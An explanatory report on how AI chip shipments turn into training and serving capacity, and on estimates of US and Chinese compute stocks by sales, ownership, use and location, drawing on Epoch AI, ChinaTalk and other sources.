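# How chip volume shapes national AI capacity: computing power in the US–China race

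## How a shipped chip becomes training and serving capacity

AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on specialised processors, and the number a country can buy, make or rent has become a standard measure in comparisons of the United States and China. This raises the questions of how a given number of chips becomes the capacity to build and run AI models, and how far that capacity decides which country leads. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese firms have since relied on weaker chips that the rules allowed, smuggled chips, chips made at home and computing power rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to add up these sources.

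According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. By the same account, China could use the chips to build some of the largest AI data centres in the world and compete with American AI infrastructure in other countries. Testing such claims requires converting the number of chips into an amount of computing work, and some capacity is lost at every step.

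### From chips to calculations

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, sold the H100 from 2022 and the H200 from 2024 (the Hopper generation), followed by the B200 and B300 (the Blackwell generation). The leading Chinese design with a published record is Huawei's Ascend 910C. Engineers count a chip's work in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, FLOP/s means FLOP per second, and one EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s. People use "compute" loosely for both the computing power available for AI and the total number of operations used for a task. Developers use compute for training (making a model) and inference (running the finished model to answer requests).

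The conversion is a single multiplication:

total FLOP = chips shipped × share installed and powered × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

The first factor, the number of chips, is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimates chip numbers from company revenue, prices and analysts' reports. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. It counts chips once they are ready for a customer to install, some time before a data centre switches them on. It does not subtract retired chips, because shipments have grown so fast that older chips make up little of the total.

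Electricity then limits how many of the delivered chips can run. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the H100 and H200 as drawing up to 700 watts each. Servers, networks and cooling also need power, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the combined rated power of its chips. Running 100,000 H200s therefore takes about 140 megawatts. The three million in the Council on Foreign Relations' scenario would need about 4.2 gigawatts, close to four times the capacity of the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch AI listed that site, at about 1.1 gigawatts, as the largest known AI data centre in its data to the end of 2025.

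Peak speed is the number on the data sheet, and it depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Fewer bits mean less precision and more speed, usually in inverse proportion. An H100 or H200 peaks at 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and at twice that in 8-bit. A fleet of 100,000 is thus 99 EFLOPS or 198 EFLOPS depending on the format, and a national total in EFLOPS means little until someone names the format. (Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high again, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers in a model because they are zeros.)

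Utilisation can mean either the share of peak speed that a chip achieves while it works or the share of time for which a fleet is working, and writers often confuse the two. Tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Blablová and Rahman cite, found that H100s reach 70–75% of their peak 16-bit speed on large matrix multiplications, the operation that suits them best. Training runs achieve a lower share because chips wait for data from one another, hardware fails and engineers restart from a saved copy. The example below assumes 40%.

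Suppose, then, that a developer has 100,000 H200s installed and powered, and trains one model on them for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds:

100,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78×10^6 ≈ 3.1×10^26 FLOP

Outside estimates put the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2×10^25 FLOP; OpenAI has published no figure. The fleet would do that much computation in six days. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, and listed it as the largest known training run. The same fleet would need 146 days to match that, and doing it in the original 90 days would require 163,000 H200s.

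These estimates cover only the run that produced the released model, but developers also use compute for experiments and failed runs. They can also reduce the compute they need through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so a developer would need 500,000 H200s a year later to keep its place on that trend with another 90-day run. Because of this growth, some analysts prefer to express a policy's effect as a compute delay, meaning how many months later a country reaches a given level of compute because of the policy.

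The same fleet could instead serve a finished model, which reads and writes text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. A model's parameters are the numbers set by training, and many large models use only a fraction of them, called the active parameters, for any one token. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP, so a model with 50 billion active parameters needs 10^11 FLOP per token. At 10% utilisation the fleet delivers 9.89×10^18 useful FLOP/s, enough for 99 million tokens a second. This comes to about 8.5 trillion tokens a day, or roughly a thousand for every person on Earth.

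Because the formula is a product, each assumption moves the result in proportion. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Training, 90 days (FLOP) | Serving (tokens a day) |
|---|---|---|
| None: 100,000 H200s, 16-bit, utilisation of 40% for training and 10% for serving | 3.1×10^26 | 8.5 trillion |
| Only 70,000 of the chips installed and powered | 2.2×10^26 | 6.0 trillion |
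| Utilisation half as high | 1.5×10^26 | 4.3 trillion |
| 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation | 6.2×10^26 | 17 trillion |
| 30 days instead of 90 | 1.0×10^26 | no change |
| 100 billion active parameters | no change | 4.3 trillion |
| 100,000 B300s instead of H200s | 7.8×10^26 | 22 trillion |

The two columns are alternatives, so a fleet that spends half its time on each task gets half of each result. Deciding how to divide that time has become harder. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

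The 10% figure is within the range measured on newer chips, though nearer the bottom. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a list of results from the industry benchmark MLPerf, reports that 288 GB300s (B300s in Nvidia's rack-scale packaging) produced 2,494,310 tokens a second with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 37 billion active parameters. That is about 8,700 tokens a second per chip, or 6.4×10^14 FLOP/s, about 26% of the chip's 16-bit peak. With Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 72 of the same chips produced 19,512 tokens a second, or 271 per chip, which is about 9% of peak. The Llama test feeds the model long documents, and the token count excludes the work of reading them. Both results come from a vendor that had tuned its software for the test. The percentages also depend on which peak is used, and the DeepSeek result is under 5% of the chip's 4-bit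 peak.

### Why peak speed misleads

Fleets contain many kinds of chip, so analysts add them up in a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by an H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Some newer studies use B300-equivalents, calculated the same way. Epoch chose 8-bit formats because they are now common in inference and in training at the major laboratories, and it calls the measure an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications.

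| Chip | 16-bit peak (10^12 FLOP/s) | H100e (8-bit) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Rated power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1.0 | 3.35 | 700 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 1,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 | 0.28–0.40 | 1.6 | 400 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | about 0.8 | 3.2 | 700 |

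Most of these figures come from Blablová and Rahman. The bandwidths of the two older flagship chips come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, the 8-bit ratings of the Huawei chips come from Epoch AI, and the H20 figures come from Nvidia's published specification. The Huawei ratings are the least certain, because published figures for the 910B differ by more than 40% and Epoch had to assume that the 910C is twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit.

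The first three rows show the problem with measuring chips in H100e. By that measure, the H100 and the H200 are equal, and the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the American export limits, is worth less than a sixth of either. Yet ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 for serving models because of its memory, shown in the memory column.

An AI chip keeps the model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. To generate each token, the chip must move every active parameter from this memory to the processor. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of worked study notes, gives the example of a small model with 7 billion parameters, which takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter. An H100 moves 3.35 TB a second, so one pass through the model takes at least 4.2 milliseconds, which limits the chip to 238 tokens a second for a single user. At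 that rate the chip does about 3×10^12 useful operations a second, a third of one per cent of its peak, because the processor spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory.

Operators get round this by batching, so that one pass through the model adds a token to each of many users' replies. The 50-billion-parameter model from the serving example takes up 50 GB when stored at 8 bits per parameter. If that is treated as the whole model, an H100 can read it 67 times a second, an H20 80 times and an H200 96 times, so the H20 serves a single user faster than the H100 does. As the batch grows, the H20's weak arithmetic limits it to about 2,960 tokens a second, but on these idealised numbers the H100 overtakes it only when each pass serves about 44 requests. In the training example, however, speed depends on arithmetic, and it would take nearly seven H20s to replace one H200.

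Memory also has to hold a KV cache for each user, which stores the intermediate results for all the text so far while the system answers. Llama 2 70B at 8 bits leaves only 10 GB free for this on an 80 GB H100, but 71 GB on a 141 GB H200. The H200 has only 1.4 times the bandwidth of the H100, but it runs that model up to 1.9 times as fast, according to the Nvidia figure that GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* repeats. The extra memory probably accounts for much of the remaining speedup. Agents add to the demand for memory because they work through long tasks in many steps. SemiAnalysis, describing such workloads in August 2026, found that long contexts strain HBM capacity and force operators to move parts of the cache to slower memory and between machines.

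In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Jason Li of Epoch AI proposed an Inference Performance Index as a better unit that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press account, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. A GB300 equals eight H200s on this index, but fewer than three on peak 8-bit speed. Li calculated that the capacity of the world's AI chips for agentic inference grew 4.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while their peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Blackwell chips made up half of the peak compute and about 73% of the inference capacity.

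The index is a model, and it leaves out the maturity of the software. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that in a check with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of the predicted throughput. The eightfold ratio would also shrink if an H200 fell short by a smaller proportion in the same test. Nvidia claims that GB300 racks can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s, but that is a vendor's best case for one model at one required response speed. The size of the advantage is uncertain, but the direction is hard to dispute. For a country that holds mostly older chips, H100e probably overstates its capacity to serve agents relative to a country that holds Blackwells. For a country with many H20s, it understates the capacity to serve ordinary requests.

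Training depends heavily on the links between chips. A frontier model does not fit on one chip, so developers spread it over thousands, which must exchange results at every step before any of them can continue. Faster links shorten the wait. According to Blablová and Rahman, Nvidia's NVLink moves up to 900 GB a second per H100 and 1,800 GB per B200, compared with 64 GB for the general-purpose PCIe 4.0 standard. H100e does not measure link speed. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China for about a year, had slower links but nearly the same arithmetic speed, so ChinaTalk counts each one as a full H100e. Software also affects training speed. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that software changes alone improved Nvidia's results by 20–85% in the November 2026 round of the MLPerf training benchmark.

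A country's total computing power is a poor guide to its training capacity unless one also knows how the chips are grouped. Frontier-usable compute is the part in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman calculated that the Ascend chips Huawei hoped to make that year could in theory perform 10^28 FLOP in a year, twenty times the estimate for training Grok 4. They still thought the chips were probably insufficient for a leading model, because dozens of developers shared them, much of the capacity went to inference, and large Ascend clusters had a history of poor utilisation.

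The last problem with peak speed is that it depends on the number format. At 8 bits a B300 performs about 5×10^15 operations a second, 2.5 times as many as an H100. At 4 bits it reaches 13.5×10^15, according to SemiAnalysis. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the fair comparison is with its 8-bit peak, which raises the ratio to 6.8. The 100,000 H200s in the example are therefore equivalent to 40,000 B300s rated at 8 bits, but to fewer than 15,000 rated at 4 bits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank that has modelled chip exports, also finds Blackwell chips far ahead of Hoppers when it rates them at 4 bits. The format also affects comparisons between America and China. The B300 is about three times as fast as Huawei's 910C at 8 bits, and nearly nine times as fast if the American chip gets its 4-bit rating. Developers use 4-bit arithmetic chiefly for inference, so the higher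 ratio applies more to serving than to training.

### Joining weaker chips: Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

A builder can compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C processors and 192 CPUs across 16 racks. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes how the system's network, the Unified Bus, uses 6,912 optical modules to give every processor a direct path to every other. Software can then treat the racks almost as one very large chip. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack.

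On paper, the Huawei system outperforms Nvidia's. Its 384 chips together provide 0.29 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, against about 0.18 for Nvidia's 72, and about twice the memory bandwidth. Its links between chips remain weaker. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei's Unified Bus has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's NVLink and that common machine-learning frameworks support it less well. They also cite a DeepSeek test in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. They read this as 60% of the H100's rated speed, which would mean the 910C ran at a creditable 80% of its own peak. If DeepSeek meant 60% of what an H100 achieves in practice, the 910C ran at somewhat under 60% of its peak.

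The first drawback of this approach is that it needs more chips. CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many processors as the Nvidia rack for about 1.6 times the peak speed, and 49 TB of high-bandwidth memory compared with the rack's 14 TB. Processors and high-bandwidth memory are both scarce in China. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, from late November 2026, also notes that linking more processors narrows the performance gap but uses more of the limited supply of domestically made chips.

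The same article cites a price of US$8 million for one CloudMatrix, from an analyst at Hutong Research, an advisory firm on China. Estimates for the Nvidia rack range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million in the sources that Epoch AI collected. The Huawei system thus costs 40–90% more per unit of peak speed. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum post, puts its cost-efficiency at around half that of the systems American companies can use, which agrees with the upper end of that range. The difference nearly disappears when the comparison is with older Nvidia chips. A CloudMatrix costs about $21,000 per processor with the network included, or $27,000 per H100e, while H100 servers have generally listed at around $35,000 per chip.

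Electricity use has to be estimated from the chips' power ratings, which total up to 269 kilowatts for the 384 processors and 72 kilowatts for the 72 B200s. Doubling these figures, as Epoch does to account for everything around the chips, gives roughly 540 and 145 kilowatts. Because the 384-processor system also performs more operations, it uses a little over twice as much electricity per operation. The true gap may be larger, since that system also powers thousands of optical modules, while Nvidia's rack connects its chips with copper cable.

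At DeepSeek's 60% figure, replacing the example's 100,000 H200s would take about 167,000 Ascend 910Cs. Those chips would fill about 430 CloudMatrix systems, which would cost $3.5 billion and draw about 230 megawatts, compared with 140 for the H200s. They would also use more than a quarter of the roughly 600,000 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. A state that wants the capacity badly enough can pay for the systems and the electricity. The chips are harder to supply, because processors used to make up for weak hardware cannot add capacity elsewhere.

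Figures from working sites show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that an operational data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses 910B and 910C chips, has 81,000 H100e, 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. That is 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 per H100e. New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100e for 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion, or 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100e. Both sets of figures are outside estimates, and site costs include buildings and power equipment as well as chips, so the ratio between the sites is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

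### Whose chips, and when

Two correct figures in H100e can differ several times over because they count different things. Often one is a stock, meaning all the chips installed (or, in most data, sold) up to a date, while the other is a flow, meaning the chips added during a period. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a stock of more than 15 million H100e worldwide, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI's estimate that chip designers sold more than 10 million H100e during 2025 is a flow. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also measures a flow, reporting that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

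At that pace, yearly sales stay close to the total stock, because the latest year makes up about 60% of everything ever sold. A country that misses a year of purchases therefore loses more than half the stock it would otherwise have, but it can recover much of the loss with one good year. Comparing one country's stock with another's yearly production is very misleading.

The other cause is that "China's compute" can mean chips that Chinese firms own, chips located in China, or chips that Chinese firms use. These totals differ when Chinese firms use remote access, which means renting chips in another country over a network. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 bankers paused work on a US$480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a data centre in Malaysia that would have served ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Those chips would have counted as China's compute by use but not by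 location. Hutong Research estimates in the same article that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms.

American developers also rent chips. Anthropic does much of its work on chips owned by Amazon or Google, two of the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

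The American lead over China, measured as the ratio of American to Chinese compute, depends on whether compute is counted by location or by user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about three-quarters of the computing performance in a dataset of large systems was located in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one, but cautioned that a machine's location does not establish who uses it. Epoch AI's customs-based count of October 2026, also by location, puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of seven to one. ChinaTalk also counted compute that Chinese firms access remotely, and in April 2026 estimated China's share at about an eighth of the world total. Counting this way must also lower the American share, because some of the chips that Chinese firms rent may be in the United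 States, and any they rent from an American cloud company are owned but not used by an American firm.

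## Sales and ownership records: the world's stock of AI chips and who holds it

There is no public register of the world's AI chips. Chipmakers publish their revenue every quarter but rarely say how many chips they sold, so most estimates of the global stock start from revenue. Epoch AI has built three linked datasets covering the chips sold, the companies that own them, and the AI developers that use them.

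### From revenue to chips

Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the computing power in the sales data, and Epoch AI is more confident of its Nvidia figures than of any others. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI processors and servers separately from its revenue from networking equipment. Epoch subtracts a few per cent from this compute revenue for software and cloud services, then splits the rest among chip models based on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. It divides each model's revenue by an estimated price to estimate how many chips were sold.

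In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, its chip for the Chinese market, before the US government stopped those sales. Epoch AI puts that at about 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue, which implies a total of about $35 billion. Nvidia said that Blackwell chips made up nearly 70%, which leaves about 17%, or $5.9 billion, for the H100 and H200. The table divides each amount by the midpoint of Epoch's price range to estimate the number of chips. It treats every Blackwell as a GB200, the rack version of the B200, worth about 2.5 H100e, and ignores the small deduction for software.

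| Chip | Revenue | Price range per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $24.5 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 660,000 | 1.67 million |
| H100 and H200 | $5.9 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 230,000 | 0.23 million |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 400,000 | 0.06 million |
| Total | $35 billion | | 1.29 million | 1.96 million |

H20s made up almost a third of the chips but only 3% of the computing power, so the number of chips sold to China is of little use unless we know which models they were. Prices at the two ends of Epoch's ranges give totals of 1.7 and 2.2 million H100e. The revenue split adds more error because it is based on remarks to investors. Epoch combines these errors with a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range, and reports the interval that contains 90% of the results.

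Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, provided a rare direct check on Epoch's estimates in late 2025. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwells outside China by October, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the Blackwell total was 3 million chips. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Epoch has not settled why its Blackwell figure is about 15% too low. It may assume Blackwell prices that are too high or assign too much revenue to Hopper. An error of this size hardly affects a comparison in which one country's total is several times another's.

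The estimates are less certain for companies that design chips for their own use. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, and Epoch estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on them in 2025. Epoch estimates the price of each model from its production cost and Broadcom's profit margin, which gives $12,000 for the newest, the v7. One research firm put the v7 at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

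Such indirect estimates can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch estimated, largely from Amazon's data centres, that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. The next month Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch's estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed number, a larger error than its usual uncertainty intervals allow for, and it has since adopted Amazon's number. Epoch's count also leaves out smaller makers and the in-house chips of Microsoft and Meta, which it believes together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

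### The stock and its growth

Epoch's documentation now gives a total of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, up from the more than 15 million that Epoch published in January 2026. Most of the increase probably comes from adding the last quarter of 2025, for which Nvidia had not yet reported sales in early January. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists 2.96 million H100e from Nvidia in that quarter, or 65.5% of the total for the five makers it covers. That puts the five makers' total at about 4.5 million, close to the difference between Epoch's two figures.

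Epoch AI has published no later total in H100e, but its growth estimates allow a rough projection. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year from 4.5 million H100e a quarter, chipmakers would have sold 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to a little over 40 million. According to Epoch AI, Google's chips contributed 2 million in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second.

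Many accounts still quote a faster rate. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's earlier analysis, puts growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, fitted this rate to the computing power sold each quarter, so it describes growth in sales rather than in the total stock. The newer rate of 2.5 times also measures sales but starts in 2024, so it leaves out 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Over two years, the older rate multiplies quarterly sales by 11 and the newer one by 6. The newer rate is the better guide to the present. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had no recorded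 sales by July 2026.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI again uses revenue to assign chips to owners. Nvidia tells investors that the large cloud companies provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each company's share. For 2025, Epoch AI attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. Large buyers pay less per chip. With a 5–10% discount and half the market, they get 3–6% more chips than the average price would imply, so Epoch AI raises their counts by that amount.

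Capital spending offers a check on these shares. Analysts estimated Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, a smaller part of Meta's capital spending would have gone to Nvidia, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI that year. Epoch thought this implausible, so it estimated Meta's 2025 share at 13%.

By the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), nearly 4 million of it in TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or about a million H100e. That was less than any single top American hyperscaler owned, and the share had fallen over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The 5% covers Huawei's chips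 and the American chips that Chinese firms bought through official channels. It excludes computing power rented abroad and smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates separately at 0.3 to 1.6 million H100e.

In this count, the five American companies held about 14 times as much as all Chinese companies, but in the customs-based count by location, the United States has only seven times as much as China. One likely reason for the difference is that customs records can include chips that reached China without any vendor recording a sale to a Chinese customer.

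Most of the remaining chips belong to smaller firms, many of them "neoclouds", young cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, publishes its power capacity. From this, Epoch estimates that CoreWeave held about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips it had bought but not yet switched on. At typical rental prices, that fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

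Most computing power outside the United States and China falls into this remainder. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support to strengthen their own AI capacity. These projects brought in about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, and Nvidia says the main customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. According to Epoch AI, companies rather than governments appear to own most of these projects.

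### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power five leading American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | H100e used (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
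| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI estimate is one of the better supported. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts each year's addition into chips by assuming that OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's other customers and that installation took between half a quarter and two quarters. This method gives 1.74 million H100e, close to the 1.64 million calculated separately from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025.

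The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. Its figure rests mainly on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain part of the difference. The interval for DeepMind is wide because Google does not say how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

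The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide at the end of 2025, so the leading American laboratories used less than 40% of them. Much of the rest served other cloud customers or ran the systems that select advertisements and posts for social media users. The gap between American and Chinese ownership therefore includes a lot of hardware that no frontier developer was using, although its owners could reassign some of it.

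The dataset has no figures for Chinese developers, so a matching American–Chinese ratio cannot be calculated from it. However, the low end of OpenAI's range is above the roughly one million H100e that all Chinese companies officially owned, and those companies also had to run their shops, search engines and video services on that hardware.

### Where the chips are

Researchers have also counted by location, at first by listing individual machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* supplied the ratio of five to one in April 2025 but is now mainly of historical interest. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* later tallied an updated list of 786 systems, but only 482 had a confirmed location and a performance figure. Epoch's customs-based count avoids this problem by using trade records and estimates of domestic production. The table counts only stocks, and its last column shows what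 remains after subtracting the two leaders.

| Count | What it adds up | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 | Performance of known large systems | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Visuals for Humans, systems to 2025 | 16-bit peak of 482 systems | 77.6% | 10.8% | 11.6% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |

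Lists of machines are most complete where owners publicise them, and Chinese owners have become secretive. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted the same kind of data up to July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned construction to 2030 because too little is known. The customs count puts a larger share outside the two leading countries than either list does, perhaps because small and medium-sized sites attract little publicity. Customs records, however, depend on honest declarations. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

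The Gulf states show how a country can host many chips that foreign firms own or use. In May 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, the Emirati company G42 and other partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 860 H100e per megawatt of computing equipment. At that density, a gigawatt of computing equipment would hold about 860,000 H100e, close to the total that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

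A count by location would credit all of this to the United Arab Emirates. A count by owner would credit it to an American hyperscaler if Oracle bought the chips, or to Epoch's "Other" category if G42 did. A count by user would credit OpenAI with whatever part it used. Gulf investors also help pay for AI projects in other countries, but none of these counts records who supplied the money.

### Storage, retirement, rental and resale

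Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. Assembly, shipping and installation then take weeks or months, so Epoch estimates that only 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025. Sales records also exclude chips that Nvidia has made but not delivered, and its inventory was worth $21 billion at that date.

This delay slightly exaggerates the American lead, because the side buying faster has more chips waiting. Huawei shipped about 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi, while official Nvidia sales to China had stopped. Removing that quarter's sales from both the Chinese and world totals raises China's share from just over 5% to nearly 6%.

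Probably few of the chips in these totals have been retired yet. Epoch estimates that an Nvidia chip likely lasts three to six years, and the chips bought in large numbers in 2023 only began to turn three years old in 2026.

Rental matters more for comparisons between countries. Oracle, for example, rents AI computing power to ByteDance, and the ownership data count those chips as Oracle's. Epoch's users dataset accounts for such rentals, but only for the five American developers it covers.

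Resold chips are the hardest to trace, because revenue records show who first bought them but seldom what those buyers did with them. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer Nvidia chips in its data centres than it had ordered. If the missing chips went to China, as Epoch AI considers possible, the ownership data still count them under "Other".

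## How much computing power China has: three ways to estimate it

Sales records show Chinese companies with about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, but they leave out smuggled chips, the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers and computing power rented abroad. Researchers have tried to fill the gap by counting chips from every source and by working back from the amount of AI work that China does. The Chinese government also publishes a national figure, in different units. The central estimates range from about 1.6 million to 2.8 million H100e for the end of 2025, and from 2.6 million to roughly 6 million for late 2026. They differ mostly because they count different things.

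### Adding up the sources of chips

The most detailed count is by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology policy. In April 2026 he added up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and remote access. His total was 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. He said he would be shocked if the figure were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

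Legal imports are the best documented part because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. They total about 460,000 H100e (395,000 to 570,000). Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, which made up three-quarters of the imported chips but less than half of the imported compute (224,000 H100e). Another 116,000 H100e came from the H800, and most of the rest came from the older A100 and its Chinese version, the A800. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of peak speed, the H20s alone would equal about 1.8 million H100s.

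Chinese-made chips add 904,000 H100e (560,000 to 1.1 million). Huawei supplied 78% of that with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, and Epoch AI found that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are weak and add only 70,500 H100e. Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon and Hygon together add about 96,000, and five smaller makers add 37,000. Uncertainty about Huawei's ratings has little effect on the national total, which falls by 110,000, or about 4%, if the 910C delivers 60% of an H100, as DeepSeek reported, rather than the 77% that ChinaTalk assumes.

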